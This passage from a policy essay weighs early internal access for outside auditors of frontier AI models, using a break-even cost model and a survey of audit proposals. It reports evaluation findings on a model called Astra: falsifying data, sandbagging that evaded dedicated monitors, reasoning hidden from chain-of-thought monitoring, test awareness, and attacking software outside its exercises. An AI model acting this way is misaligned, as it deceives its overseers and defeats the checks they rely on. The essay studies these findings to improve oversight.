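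OpenAI's figures contradict the letter on deception. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not regard such low rates as substantial evidence, because it had little time and Astra often said it was being tested. At the same reasoning setting, Astra said this in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. Apollo could not compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure because it had not been able to see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

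OpenAI's own comparison has a similar weakness. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check can only detect awareness that appears in the reasoning text, and Astra now puts less of its thinking into text. To find out whether unspoken awareness explained the improvement, an auditor would have to look at the activations or steer them.

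The cause of the fall in monitorability is disputed. A model with recurrent depth passes its activations through some of the same layers several times, so it can do more computing before it writes each word. According to Fortune (2026), this saves computing power but leaves part of the model's reasoning unexpressed, which worried safety experts. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain why Astra controls its reasoning better. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at the company, attributed the fall to greater intelligence. Outsiders can't easily check this without details of the design.

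The answer affects how urgently auditors need another source of evidence. If recurrent depth caused the decline in readability, a company could restore some of it by giving up recurrent depth. If greater capability caused it, other developers should expect the same decline as their models improve. Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond one company's design. In August, the nonprofit lab Transluce found that models adapt to the person they think they are talking to, and are more cautious with employees of AI labs. The effect was small on average, but older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this.

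The decline also reduces the value of the access that outside evaluators already have. When Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models in early 2026, that access included raw chains of thought. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still expects to rely mainly on monitoring them, but *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI names activation monitoring among the possible replacements. It also promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit", but does not say what the limit is.

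Behavioural testing as a whole did not get weaker. Monitors given only the model's actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra hid stolen figures more clumsily. The UK AI Security Institute also caught Astra attacking software projects outside its simulated hacking exercises, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out.

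Evaluators lose the most by waiting when misbehaviour looks like honest failure. When instructed to do badly on tests, Astra did so in ways that even monitors built to detect sandbagging missed. Fine-tuning has worked best against sandbagging, so this result supports asking for fine-tuning access now more than it supports asking for access to read activations.

### The break-even calculation

A decision-maker can set the cost of early access against the cost of delay. Four quantities matter:

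- **c** is the yearly cost of keeping access open, including any behavioural testing it displaces.
- **p** is the chance in any given year that internal tools become useful, meaning that they add something worthwhile to the best behavioural audit.
- **L** is the number of years it takes to arrange access.
- **D** is the yearly loss from lacking access once the tools work.

If p is the same every year, the average wait for useful tools is 1/p years. Someone who secures access now therefore pays c/p on average before the tools work. Someone who waits pays nothing during that time, but then spends L years without access and loses D × L. Acting early pays if

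D × L > c / p

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.3 and L = 1.5. The average wait is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, so early access costs about 3.3c, while waiting costs 1.5D. Early access is the better choice if D is more than about 2.2c. If keeping access open costs $1 million a year, early access is better when the loss from lacking it is more than about $2.2 million a year.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how large D has to be, as a multiple of c, for early access to be worthwhile.

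| Yearly chance that tools become useful | L = 0.5 years | L = 1.5 years | L = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 20c | 6.7c | 3.3c |
| p = 0.3 | 6.7c | 2.2c | 1.1c |
| p = 0.5 | 4c | 1.3c | 0.7c |

A sceptic who expects slow progress and quick negotiations would need D to be 20 times c, while a supporter who expects fast progress and slow negotiations would need it to be only 0.7 times c. They could agree about the harm of lacking good tools and still make opposite choices.

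Any benefit that access provides now lowers its net cost, c. Suppose access costs $1 million a year and the auditor already gets $600,000 worth of assurance from fine-tuning models to check for sandbagging. Then c is $400,000, and the threshold for D falls from $2.2 million to about $890,000. If the present benefit exceeds the cost, access is worthwhile even if the tools never improve. Access can also displace other testing, which raises c. If it prevents the auditor from running behavioural tests worth $500,000 a year, c rises from $1 million to $1.5 million and the threshold rises to $3.3 million.

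An early start saves less than the full L if the tools begin to work before the arrangements are complete. If payments and arrangements both start now, and tools arrive at a steady rate of 0.3 a year, an early start saves about 1.2 years of delay on average instead of 1.5, which raises the threshold from 2.2c to about 2.8c.

Access might also speed up the development of tools. Suppose it raised p from 0.2 to 0.3. The average wait would fall from 5 years to 3.3, so early action would bring working tools into use about 3.2 years sooner, counting the 1.5 years of delay avoided. The threshold would then be only about 1.1c. Supporters have this effect in mind when they say that tools improve through use on real models. I expect the gain from a single auditor's access to be smaller, since researchers can do much of that work on open models.

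Less readable reasoning raises D, because auditors lose more by lacking internal tools when they have less text to read. It doesn't by itself make the tools work, so it is no reason to raise p. New designs could lower p for a while if researchers have to adapt their tools to them.

Each year without useful tools is also some evidence that p is lower than the decision-maker thought. With D = 4c and L = 1.5, early access is no longer worth its cost once p falls below 1/6, or about 17%. A funder can record this threshold at the start and review the grant against it, which makes it harder to keep paying out of habit.

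These costs often fall on different people. The developer bears most of the security risk and staff time, while much of D falls on the public if a dangerous model passes its audit. A company can refuse access because its own costs exceed its own benefits, even when access would be a net benefit to society. This is a reason for a regulator to do the calculation as well as the company.

### How long arrangements take

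The right value of L depends on what the auditor wants. Arranging for outside evaluators to work inside a company can be quick. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The two organizations had worked together before, since METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

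Legal duties take longer. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, starting on 1 January 2028. The L of 1.5 comes from this interval of almost 18 months. It excludes the time spent drafting and passing the bill, so a legislature that waited until the tools worked would face a longer delay.

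The EU's Code of Practice shows that a duty can be adopted before its requirements are clear. The code introduced a duty to give outside evaluators adequate access in July 2025, and six months later Charnock and colleagues were still proposing what that should mean in practice. The period of access can also shrink during negotiation. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a US order of June 2026 asked for a month of government access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

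Secure access to a model's internals seems likely to take longest. About two years passed between OpenMined's rehearsal with GPT-2 and the double-blind evaluation of a commercial Gemini model in August 2026, which used only the model's replies. For tests that read activations with the same protection, L could plausibly be 3 years.

A decision-maker can also shorten L without paying for full access. An auditor and a developer could agree now on which operations to permit, then rehearse the procedure once a year on an open model. Suppose, again for illustration, that this standby agreement costs a fifth of c each year and cuts the delay from 1.5 years to half a year. With p = 0.3, the agreement costs about 0.67c on average before the tools work and saves one year of D, so it is worth buying if D exceeds about 0.67c.

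Full access would save the remaining half-year for a further 2.7c, which is worth paying only if D exceeds about 5.3c. Under these assumptions, the standby agreement is the best of the three choices when D is between 0.67c and 5.3c. That range includes 2.2c, the value of D above which full access beats waiting.

### What the current proposals cover

Evaluators and companies talked a great deal about access in the second half of 2026, but most of what they proposed or promised concerns people, documents and systems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions:

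1. Evaluators should be independent of the company and keep editorial control.
2. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, with only limited and temporary redactions.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators should get access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

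The fifth condition covers the systems, data, tools and offices that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments, as well as candid private conversations with employees. It does not mention weights or activations, so an evaluator could use it to claim access to activations only if the company's own risk team reads them. Stephen Casper, whose 2024 paper started the current demand for white-box audits, is among the signatories.

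Putting auditors inside a company can compromise their independence in a way that access through an interface does not. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need people more than documents, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also worries that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, says the arrangement is a recipe for "cultural capture". An auditor who fits probes through a remote interface avoids that social pressure but can't ask the engineer at the next desk why a probe gave a strange result.

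Redaction may also affect findings about internals more than other findings. In its October assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Details of how a model works internally clearly fit that description, so an auditor who reads activations will probably face a dispute over what she may publish.

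The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is less specific than the open letter. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. An auditor could test a control that relies on probes by looking at activations, but the four layers don't give the auditor a right to do so.

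Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The gap she describes is real, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, is more ambitious. It makes deep and secure access to non-public information part of the definition of an audit. It sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should withstand attempts by the company to deceive the auditor. Non-public information includes activations, meeting minutes and training logs, so the definition allows white-box access without singling it out. Charnock and colleagues' proposal for the EU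 Code is the only one of these documents to rank white-box access explicitly.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine how a model was made as well as the finished product. Its reason is that a tendency to scheme might appear partway through training and then disappear from view before release, when auditors usually get their first look. MINT Lab describes three tiers in the proposal:

- In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test versions of the model saved during training, either through an interface or by having the developer run a fixed set of tests.
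- In data evaluations, they also see the training examples, the tasks and reward models used in reinforcement learning, and the model's attempts.
- In process reviews, they examine each decision the developer took during training and how it responded to warning signs.

None of these tiers requires activations, but checkpoint access can make internal methods possible. Apollo has fine-tuned saved versions of an OpenAI model from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Apollo had to train the saved versions to get this result, which it could not have done through a chat interface. Auditors with activations could also compare each saved version with the next, a method that worked well on narrowly trained models.

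| Rule or proposal | Standing | What outsiders get | Does it cover model internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Open letter, September 2026 | The systems, data, tools, offices and staff that senior risk employees use | Only where the company's own risk staff use them |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | A check on whether safety controls work | No stated right |
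| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal, January 2026 | Deep, secure access to non-public information | It allows for them |
| Access levels for the EU Code | Proposal, January 2026 | Three levels of access to the model, with matching information | Yes, fully at the top level and partly at the middle one |
| Training-run assessments | Proposal, July 2026 | Saved versions, training data and the developer's decisions | Saved versions, but not activations |
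| EU Code of Practice | Duty on companies that sign | Adequate access, information and time | Undefined |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Compliance audits with published summaries | No stated right |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls are due a month later, and the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The auditors will therefore sign contracts before they know the standards they will use to judge the controls. An auditor who wants the option of fine-tuning a model or reading its activations has to get it into that contract, since the accord does not provide for adding it later.
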